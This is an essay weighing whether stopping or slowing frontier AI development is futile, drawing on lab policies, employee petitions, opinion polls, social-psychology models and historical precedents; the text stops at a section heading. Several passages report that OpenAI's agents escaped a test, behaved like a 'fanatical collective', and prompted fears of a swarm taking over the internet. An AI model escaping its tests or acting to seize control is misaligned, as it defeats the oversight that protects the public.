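Leaving helps if h(1 − r) is greater than b, where h is the risk that the person's work adds, r is the share of that risk that would come back because others took over the work, and b is the risk that the person prevents by staying, for instance by doing safety research. If h is 10 and b is 1, leaving helps only if r is below 0.9. If the replacement is more reckless, r can be greater than 1, and then leaving does harm even if b is zero.

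For an ordinary engineer at a company with many qualified applicants, r is probably close to 1. It should be lower for the few people who can invent better training methods, because the company would struggle to replace them. Someone who works only on safety has a small h and perhaps a large b, so the argument suits them best. In September 2026, two people at Anthropic who agreed about the danger responded to it differently. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and said that those building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the company, replied that Coxon was correct.

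The argument is weaker for a company that is ahead. If the leader stops and its nearest rival is six months behind, the next advance may come about six months later, which is the kind of delay Grace thought worth having. A leader also makes its rivals hurry, and Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

An engineer who says "my leaving wouldn't matter" may be right, but that doesn't mean the staff together can't slow the company down. Each of a thousand engineers may be easy to replace while the other 999 stay. If all of them left at once, the company would have nobody to train the newcomers.

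Some philosophers think r is irrelevant. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thought that adding up consequences leaves out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. That may be a good reason for George to refuse, but it doesn't mean his refusal would slow the weapons' development.

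The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling guilty. He described displacement of responsibility, in which people attribute their conduct to an authority's orders. An executive who says that competition leaves no choice similarly attributes the company's conduct to the market. The argument that someone worse will build the technology if they don't also resembles another mechanism Bandura described, in which people make their conduct look better by comparing it with something more harmful. But this argument depends on a claim about what would happen otherwise, which can be right, whereas "I was following orders" is used as an excuse even when disobedience would have saved lives.

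The claim that stopping is useless is convenient for anyone with a large salary and shares in the company. It may still be true, but their word is poor evidence for it. If an executive would say it whether or not it was true, hearing him say it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of r. Better evidence would be how far behind the rivals are, how many people could do the job, and what competitors did the last time a company held back.

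### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, went against the replacement argument. It listed the protections that models would need as they became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic could revise the policy, but as written, the company would have had to stop in that case even if nobody else did.

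Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Semafor's summary of their views, they suggested around that time that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators' involvement. Hassabis was open to a pause if it applied to everyone.

On 24 February Anthropic dropped its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, argues that if one developer paused and others carried on, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

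This is the replacement argument with r at 1 or higher. The point about safety research is reasonable, especially if Amodei is right that the newest models are the most useful to study. The point about pace is less convincing, because developers with weak protections would set the pace only if they were the fastest of those left, and even then the pace might be slower than Anthropic's.

The policy's history also suggests that one company's promises can make a difference. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If rivals respond to what Anthropic does, a pause might have influenced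 them too. Anthropic could answer that a safety test is easier for rivals to copy than a decision to stop earning more money.

Its defenders can add that a company shouldn't keep a promise on paper that it no longer intends to honour. That is a good reason to announce the change openly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right to change its mind.

### Offers to slow down together

On 4 June, Anthropic explained in *When AI builds itself* why it might want to stop after all. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and the length of task that AI systems could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Anthropic feared that people might lose control of AI that could design its own successors. It offered to join a verified pause, but worded the offer as an expectation, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause",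 and made it depend on systems for checking compliance that didn't exist yet.

According to the post, much of what a coordinated pause would need is still missing. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what triggers and ends a pause and somebody to settle disputes. Countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind nuclear treaties. Anthropic said it would help develop the necessary systems, but it rejected stopping alone. It could do that at once, but the main effect would be to "change who the front-runner is".

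Critics questioned both the offer and its premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. The Internet Governance Project (2026) has published research disputing that premise. If that research is right, a company has much less reason to stop and needs no excuse for continuing.

Staff at AI companies made their own appeal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", as a request that the American government help build the tools to slow AI down if this ever became necessary. A copy of the first day's list, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The very senior signatories included Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call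 for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but they did not ask for a slowdown to begin or promise to stop work. Asking for that option is hard to reconcile with fatalism, since there is no point in requesting it if one believes a slowdown can never work. But signing required little of people who were in a better position than almost anyone to slow AI down themselves.

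In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down, because AI was now speeding up its own development and the escaped agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to taking only one of the three steps in his plan on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress would have to wait for other companies and governments.

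In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be made safe. He doesn't want a halt, so he is not resigned to the race. Even if a halt were feasible, he would still have the last two reasons to oppose it.

This doesn't quite contradict the June post, since a company can want the world to have the option of a pause without wanting to use it now. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", which is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's claim that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Perhaps Amodei thinks that a leading company's decision to stop for that reason would alarm governments into acting, or that Anthropic should refuse to take part in a catastrophe even if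 it couldn't prevent one. Either way, he accepts that the replacement argument doesn't always justify continuing.

### Whether the offer is real

When a company says it would stop if others did, it may believe that the others never will, which makes the statement a polite form of fatalism. It may be making an offer it would honour. Or it may be trying to look responsible, influence regulation or hold back its rivals.

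The case for positioning begins with the timing of the June post, which came less than a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS notes in *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. The blog Live in the Future argues that a coordinated pause would freeze the competition when Anthropic was ahead in revenue and valuation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set the pace. Trent says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The offer is also conditional, so Anthropic gives up nothing until others meet the condition.

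Defenders can use some of the same figures, because a company growing as fast as Anthropic has a lot to lose from a pause. Live in the Future puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion in December 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026, and estimates that a six-month pause would cost the leading labs a combined total of more than $60 billion in annualised revenue. The moat theory also fails to explain why employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", because a freeze would have left their employers behind Anthropic. The fear inside the companies is probably real, since Coxon gave up his job over it.

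Sincere fear and commercial interest can exist in the same person. A commitment that only a sincere company would accept would help show whether its offer to stop if others do is real. Anthropic could sign a contract with an independent auditor that names the companies that have to stop, the evidence that would prove they had, and the date by which Anthropic would follow. It could also deposit $10 billion, which it would lose only if it broke that commitment.

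A bluffer would have to weigh the chance that the others would stop. If it put that chance at one in five, the contract would cost it $2 billion on average, but at one in a hundred the cost would be only $100 million, which might be a reasonable price for looking responsible. The test therefore works badly while no one expects the others to stop. A sincere company would also have to spend money and give up secrets to make a joint halt more likely, which a fatalist would consider a waste.

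Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Granting that access is evidence against fatalism, but weaker evidence of a willingness to stop, because a company that intends to keep going can also benefit from having its safety work checked.

Giving up part of a lead would be more telling. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a proposal that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research, while everyone else got access to it. Its writer opposes slowing AI down and meant the proposal as a test of people who say they want to. A company whose model writes most of its code would give up a lot by complying. It wouldn't stop progress, as the writer claimed, because rivals could use the model to overtake the leader. But a leader could stop using its own model for this research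 for a fixed period and invite the others to do the same, much like the temporary pause that Irving proposed.

Employees could make a conditional promise of their own, pledging to stop work on more capable models once, say, a thousand colleagues at the leading labs had made the same pledge. Nobody would risk a job by stopping alone, and the companies would find it much harder to replace a thousand people than one. "Pacing the Frontier" shows that this many will sign a request to the government, but 267 of them signed anonymously, perhaps because they didn't want their employers to know they had signed even a request.

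## What the public wants, what it expects, and what people think others want

Anyone deciding whether to join a campaign for a halt has to guess what other people want and will do. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, and most say it is. Pollsters have seldom asked what people expect to happen, and hardly ever what they think others want.

### Opposing superhuman AI and expecting it anyway

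The best comparison of what people want with what they expect comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute. The survey uses "superhuman AI" to mean essentially the same thing as superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. The other opponents wanted proof first that it could be controlled and made safe. Yet 67% of those surveyed expected somebody to develop it, and only 23% expected something to prevent it.

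Because 64% and 67% add up to 131%, at least 31% of adults must both object to building superhuman AI as things stand and expect it to be built. Some of them may be resigned, but others may expect developers to prove it safe first, in which case they would get what they want. The figures don't show whether any of the 30% who want it never built also expect it to be built. Since 30% and 67% add up to less than 100%, that whole group could in theory have expected prevention or been unsure.

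Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about the abilities of current AI. The last column of the table shows the smallest share of each group that could have given both answers.

| Score on the test | Opposed superhuman AI under current conditions | Expected it to be developed | Must have given both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 77% | 49% |
| Moderate | 64% | 66% | 30% |
| Low | 49% | 54% | 3% |

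The test scores are weak evidence that people who learn more about AI dislike the race more and have less hope of stopping it, because some questions asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone impressed by AI would do well on those questions and would also expect superhuman AI, without knowing any more than others about whether governments could stop it. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, with only 59% expecting superhuman AI and 36% expecting something to prevent it.

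The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter and the later appeal for a prohibition, so it had an interest in finding a lot of opposition. Before answering, respondents read about the benefits and the risks. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts. This may have made them more likely to expect superhuman AI.

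Expecting superhuman AI is also different from believing that nobody can stop it. A respondent who gave a halt a 40% chance would still answer that superhuman AI will be developed, but might think a large campaign could raise the chance of a halt to 60%. Some of the 23% who expected prevention thought the technology itself would fall short, rather than that political action would stop it.

### Little control and little trust

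*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while only 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier. The privacy survey also found that people wanted control but felt powerless. But a person can feel unable to avoid using a chatbot at work and still think that Congress could stop the race to superintelligent AI.

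Confidence in the government is more relevant, since nearly every proposal for a halt depends on governments. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The overall figure changed little because the parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

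Trump had replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than what governments can do in general. In Abramson and colleagues' terms, they blamed a passing cause. A Democrat who distrusts this government may expect better from the next one. But in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, more than chose either party.

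The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people must therefore want more regulation from a government they don't expect to regulate well. That could lead them to give up or to vote for somebody else.

### Why the share ranges from 55% to 77%

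*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, four of them from September and October.

| Pollster and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should AI companies stop, slow down, continue or speed up developing powerful systems? The first two options ended "until their safety can be evaluated". | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
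| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |

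The margins of error are between 2.5 and 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a range of 22 points. The highest and lowest figures come from the two polls that asked what companies should do, which were taken only about a week apart. Support for slowing down was similar in both, at 47% and 43%. Most of the difference was in support for stopping, at 30% and 12%.

Quinnipiac offered respondents a stop that applied only to powerful systems and would last until their safety was evaluated. The CBS poll offered a stop to AI development in general, with no stated end. Giving a reason and an end point probably made stopping more attractive, and mentioning safety may have influenced people who had not been thinking about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 14% of respondents wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 37% in the CBS poll.

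The other three polls asked about speed, and someone can think AI is moving too quickly without wanting anyone to intervene. Fox News also asked about the use of AI rather than its development, and ran its poll in January, months before OpenAI's agents escaped. Because the polls differ in several ways at once, nobody can tell how much each difference affected the results.

Wording made as much difference in 2023. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents that year thought AI development was too fast, while 72% of voters in a YouGov poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) preferred slowing it down. A comparison with a figure from autumn 2026 would show a sharp rise in concern if it started from the 49%, but hardly any if it started from the 72%.

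### How many people want a halt

CBS News concluded in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Only people who want a halt can be resigned to not getting one, and they make up at most 12% of adults by CBS's wording and at most 30% by Quinnipiac's.

In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That figure may overstate how many want a pause, because respondents rated each policy separately and 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have supported both, although development can't pause and continue slowly at the same time. Many of them may have supported any form of caution.

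Competition with China worries the public less than it worries politicians, at least when pollsters set it against safety. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Favouring a "careful" approach doesn't commit voters to much, however. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked about leadership by itself, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it mattered little or not at all. Three times as many Americans thought China was the more advanced country as thought the United States was, although American companies are ahead. Someone who believes China is ahead may think a pause would leave the United States even further behind.

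Voters are more divided over international coordination than over slowing AI down. In a May poll, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose independence. An international halt would require coordination, so it would probably have much less support than slowing down in general.

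### Questions that pollsters have not asked

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample whether a halt is possible. The nearest thing is an online reader poll in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. Of 1,787 self-selected respondents, 46% wanted to stop AI development now and another 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards were in place. Most of those who left comments thought it was already too late. One resigned reader thanked God for being old enough not to see the results.

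These readers don't represent the public, and the commenters may not represent the readers. The poll didn't include a question about whether stopping was possible, so nobody knows how many of the 46% agreed with the comments.

There is also less evidence from outside the United States, although a lasting halt would need other countries to take part. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes British opinion as similar to American. People in both countries are more concerned than optimistic about AI. They broadly support regulation but don't trust technology companies or governments to carry it out well. Two rich, English-speaking democracies are a poor guide to the rest of the world, and public opinion in China would matter a great deal.

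### What everyone supposedly knows

Another Live Science reader wrote, "everyone knows there's no shoving that genie back in the bottle". The reader is making a claim about AI and also about what other people believe. If the claim about other people is wrong and many people make the same mistake, this is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not.

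Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error about what others think. It would exist here if most people wanted a halt and each of them thought the others didn't. The psychologist Miller (2023) contrasts it with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others are more like them than they really are. Someone who wants a halt and overestimates how many others agree is showing false consensus.

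In a well-known example from the early 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than they thought the average student was. Another study asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), students who wrongly thought their views differed from those of other students were less inclined to act on them and felt more alienated. This was a correlation, so feeling alienated might also have made students more likely to misjudge what others thought.

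People often infer others' opinions from their behavior, which could mislead them about what others think of AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, while 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Someone who sees young colleagues using chatbots all day could easily conclude that they approve of where AI is going.

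A false belief of this kind can become true because people act on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Its depositors rush to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it does fail. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, if everyone who wants a halt decides not to campaign because they think nobody else will, no halt happens and they all seem to have been right.

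But a prophecy fulfils itself only if the outcome would otherwise have been different. Merton's bank was sound before the rumour. If a huge campaign for a halt would also have failed, because some government would have raced regardless, people who predicted failure were simply right. The two cases are hard to distinguish afterwards, because in both, people predicted no halt and none happened.

### One person in a hundred

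People can also stay passive without misjudging what others want. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who have to be rioting before he joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99.

The first person breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

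If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter. The first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because the next two people would each need to see two others rioting first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster who asked both crowds how they felt about rioting would find practically no difference.

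When n people are acting, everyone with a threshold of n or less joins, and the process stops when nobody new joins. In the first crowd, n + 1 people have a threshold of n or less, so somebody else is always ready to join. In the second, the only person with a threshold of 1 or less is already acting, so nobody else joins.

People might likewise join a protest against the AI race only once enough others have. Two countries with nearly identical poll results could then have a mass movement in one and a lone protester in the other, so the lack of a movement is weak evidence that people don't care. The difference that acting makes, d, can also vary enormously from person to person. In the first crowd, the person with a threshold of 1 brings in 98 others by joining, while the lone rioter in the second crowd brings in nobody.

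A small change can also restart the process. Suppose somebody persuades the most reluctant person in the second crowd, whose threshold is 99, to act regardless of what others do. Two people now start, and the two with thresholds of 2 join them. Those with thresholds of 3 and 4 follow, and eventually all 100 take part.

Underestimating how many others are acting can have the same effect as a missing threshold. If people in the first crowd notice only half of those who are acting, the person with a threshold of 1 needs two rioters in order to notice one, so he stays out and the riot again ends with one person. Real campaigns can have invisible participants too. Colleagues could count the anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" but couldn't tell whether any came from people they knew.

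Among other things, the model leaves out that people care who is acting as well as how many, and that they can talk to each other beforehand. Conditional pledges, like the one AI employees could make, let people reveal their thresholds before anyone takes a risk. The model also covers only how a movement grows, not what it achieves. All 100 people could march for a halt and the government could still ignore them.

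### How people misjudge opinion on climate change

The strongest evidence that people underestimate support for dealing with a global danger comes from research on climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of the country was worried about climate change or supported particular policies. They compared the answers with national polls that had used the same policy descriptions.

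| | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Support renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents underestimated public support. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average respondent believed nearly the reverse. Both Democrats and Republicans underestimated support, as did people in every state.

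Part of the gap may have nothing to do with climate, because people tend to underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*). But that tendency alone would pull guesses about a large majority down towards 50%, and these averages were well below 50%. Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among conservatives, people in more conservative places and those who followed conservative news. They also mention that beliefs about public opinion can lag years behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed and policy has not.

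The pattern extends beyond the United States. Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. On average, people thought only 43% of their compatriots would, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024). The average guess was too low in every country, and only 30% of people believed a majority in their own country was willing.

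People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so the 69% may be too high and the guesses may be closer to the share who would really pay. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), an American study by several of the same researchers, partly answers this objection. Participants divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and some, chosen at random, had their choice carried out with real money. People underestimated these donations too.

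Americans seem to misjudge each other's views on the distant future in a similar way. In eight studies with 6,464 people, Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) found that Americans vastly underestimate each other's support for institutions that would represent and protect people not yet born (*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*). *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) reports that they also underestimate each other's concern for those people. Preventing human extinction would protect future generations, but a person can support a parliamentary committee for them without wanting to stop AI.

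### Whether people misjudge opinion on AI

No study appears to have tested whether people underestimate support for slowing or halting AI. The closest, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), found an error in the other direction. In a survey and three laboratory experiments, each with 247 to 309 people, participants consistently underestimated how positive others felt about AI, and this made the participants less willing to use it themselves.

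People can like AI tools without approving of the race to superintelligence, and the polls suggest that many use chatbots while wanting development to slow down. People could therefore underestimate both how much others like today's AI and how many want to restrain the next generation. But they could also judge others' worry fairly accurately, since newspapers have reported the polls widely. The climate results are a reason to investigate whether people misjudge each other's views on AI, but it would be premature to tell resigned people that they are part of a silent majority for a halt.

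Researchers who study what people think others want will have to word their questions carefully. Suppose the average American guesses that 55% of the public wants companies to slow down or stop. That guess would be exactly right by CBS's question and 22 points too low by Quinnipiac's. Sparkman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the pollsters' descriptions of each policy. A study of AI should do the same and ask about slowing and stopping separately, because people might be right about one and wrong about the other.

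### Telling people what others think

If passivity rests on a mistake about other people, correcting the mistake should make them more active. Three teams have tested this for climate change by telling some participants the true figures:

- Andre and colleagues told Americans either that 62% of the population tries to fight global warming or that 79% thinks people should.
- Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite, in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, told Americans how many registered voters support a carbon tax. Participants then divided $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for one, and named the lowest payment they would accept for joining an online discussion of climate policy.
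- Geiger and colleagues told people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots believe that humans are changing the climate.

| | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Andre and colleagues | Donations rose by $12 or $16, from about $255. Support for climate policies rose. | Willingness to engage in political activism |
| Galdikiene and colleagues | People accepted a lower payment for joining a discussion. | Donations and support for climate policies |
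| Geiger and colleagues | People were very slightly more willing to express their opinion. | Willingness to change their lifestyle, support for government action, and belief that citizens could prevent the harm together |

Correcting the mistake sometimes changes behaviour, but not by much. Donations in the first study rose by about 5% or 6%. In the studies by Galdikiene and Geiger and their colleagues, the correction mainly made people more willing to talk. That could still matter, because people who think their views are unpopular tend to keep quiet, and their silence makes those views seem rarer than they are. If a few more of them speak up, others may notice and do the same.

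Correcting people's estimates of public support can also discourage them. In the carbon tax experiment, those who had overestimated support gave less after learning the actual figure. A campaigner who tells everyone that 55% of Americans want companies to slow down or stop will encourage people who had guessed 30% and may disappoint those who had guessed 80%. She shouldn't quote 77% instead without saying what question people were asked.

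The last result in the table matters most for fatalism. Geiger and colleagues found very strong evidence that learning how many people agreed did not change people's belief that they could prevent the harm together. A small follow-up in Brazil suggests that people had still taken in the information, since it raised participants' estimates of how many Brazilians agreed by about 11 percentage points.

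A fatalist about AI could react in the same way. He may know that 71% of voters think AI is advancing too quickly, but reply that 72% wanted to slow it down in 2023 and the companies sped up anyway. Public support that produces no results could confirm his belief that effort is useless. To change his mind, campaigners would have to show him that public opinion can affect what governments and companies do.

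People who already think a campaign could work, but don't want to be alone in it, are easier to help. In Granovetter's model of crowds, people join because they see others acting, not because of what others privately think. A poll shows only opinions, so a list of neighbours or colleagues who have signed their names might persuade these people more than a poll would.

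## What past and present attempts to restrain a technology show

People have stopped several useful technologies, so fatalists are wrong when they claim, as they often do, that it has never happened. But a past example strengthens the case for halting AI only if it resembles AI in how much the technology was worth to those who gave it up, how many of them had to agree, how easily they could detect cheating, and how fast the technology was advancing.

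### Eight months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of human gut bacteria. He postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

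The scientists who called in 1974 for a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments couldn't punish anyone who ignored them, and many colleagues thought they were exaggerating the risk. Paul Berg, who led the group, later wrote that everyone complied anyway. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The American government turned these rules into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents didn't happen. Insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982.

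So ambitious scientists did stop at a time when rivals could have overtaken them. The 2023 open letter asked AI labs for a similar pause of a few months to write safety rules. But most of the biologists worked at universities on public money, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg said he thought scientists had to act early, because it is too late once company researchers dominate a field. Company researchers already dominate AI. The moratorium also covered only some experiments and ended with permission to carry on, so it is a better precedent for Amodei's pacing than for a ban.

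### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. That year Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, argued in *Remaking Eden* that parents' demand would bring cloning and genetic engineering into human reproduction, whatever governments wanted. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person there or anywhere else. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Technical difficulty is part of the explanation, though a smaller part since 2018, when a laboratory in Shanghai announced it had cloned two monkeys.

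The restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on to its own children, came closer to failing. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to try this on babies until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that one mother had given birth to twin girls. A third child was later born from another pregnancy. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

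A fatalist can say that somebody always breaks a ban, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited babies. A supporter of restraint can reply that he expected fame but went to prison, and that nobody has publicly repeated the experiment. Both are right. A ban on editing babies can still work after one violation, because the harm is limited to a few children and their descendants, but one violation might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence if a single system could cause the catastrophe.

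The temptation to clone people or edit embryos was also fairly weak. Few people want a clone, and parents afraid of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested instead of edited. If somebody found a safe way to edit embryos for intelligence or long life, the ban would be much harder to maintain. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

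### Fewer bombs than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was haunted by the feeling that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Four countries had them then, and more than sixty years later nine do. Kennedy was a pessimist but not a fatalist, since he had added "unless we are successful", and he pressed for agreements that helped keep the number below his forecast.

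Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. International inspectors checked their reactors and fuel. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which abandoned their weapons programmes and kept American protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Governments value few technologies more than nuclear weapons, so these cases are the best evidence that states can choose to go without a powerful weapon they are able to build.

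But most of those states gave up nuclear weapons they didn't yet have. The United States and the Soviet Union kept racing, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. A treaty modelled on this one could keep new countries out of the race to superintelligence while America and China continued it.

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s also wanted to stop the countries in the lead. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both verifiably stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, between half a million and a million people marched in New York. Voters in nine states approved freeze resolutions that year, and the House of Representatives passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. President Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. He won 49 of the 50 states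 in 1984, and the freeze never happened.

Three years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side let the other's inspectors permanently monitor the gates of a missile factory. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, while others credit Gorbachev or Reagan's military build-up. If Wittner is right, a campaign can fail to get what it asks for and still help bring about a more limited deal. A fatalist in 1984 would have correctly predicted that the freeze would fail, but probably wouldn't have expected the missile deal. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

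### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

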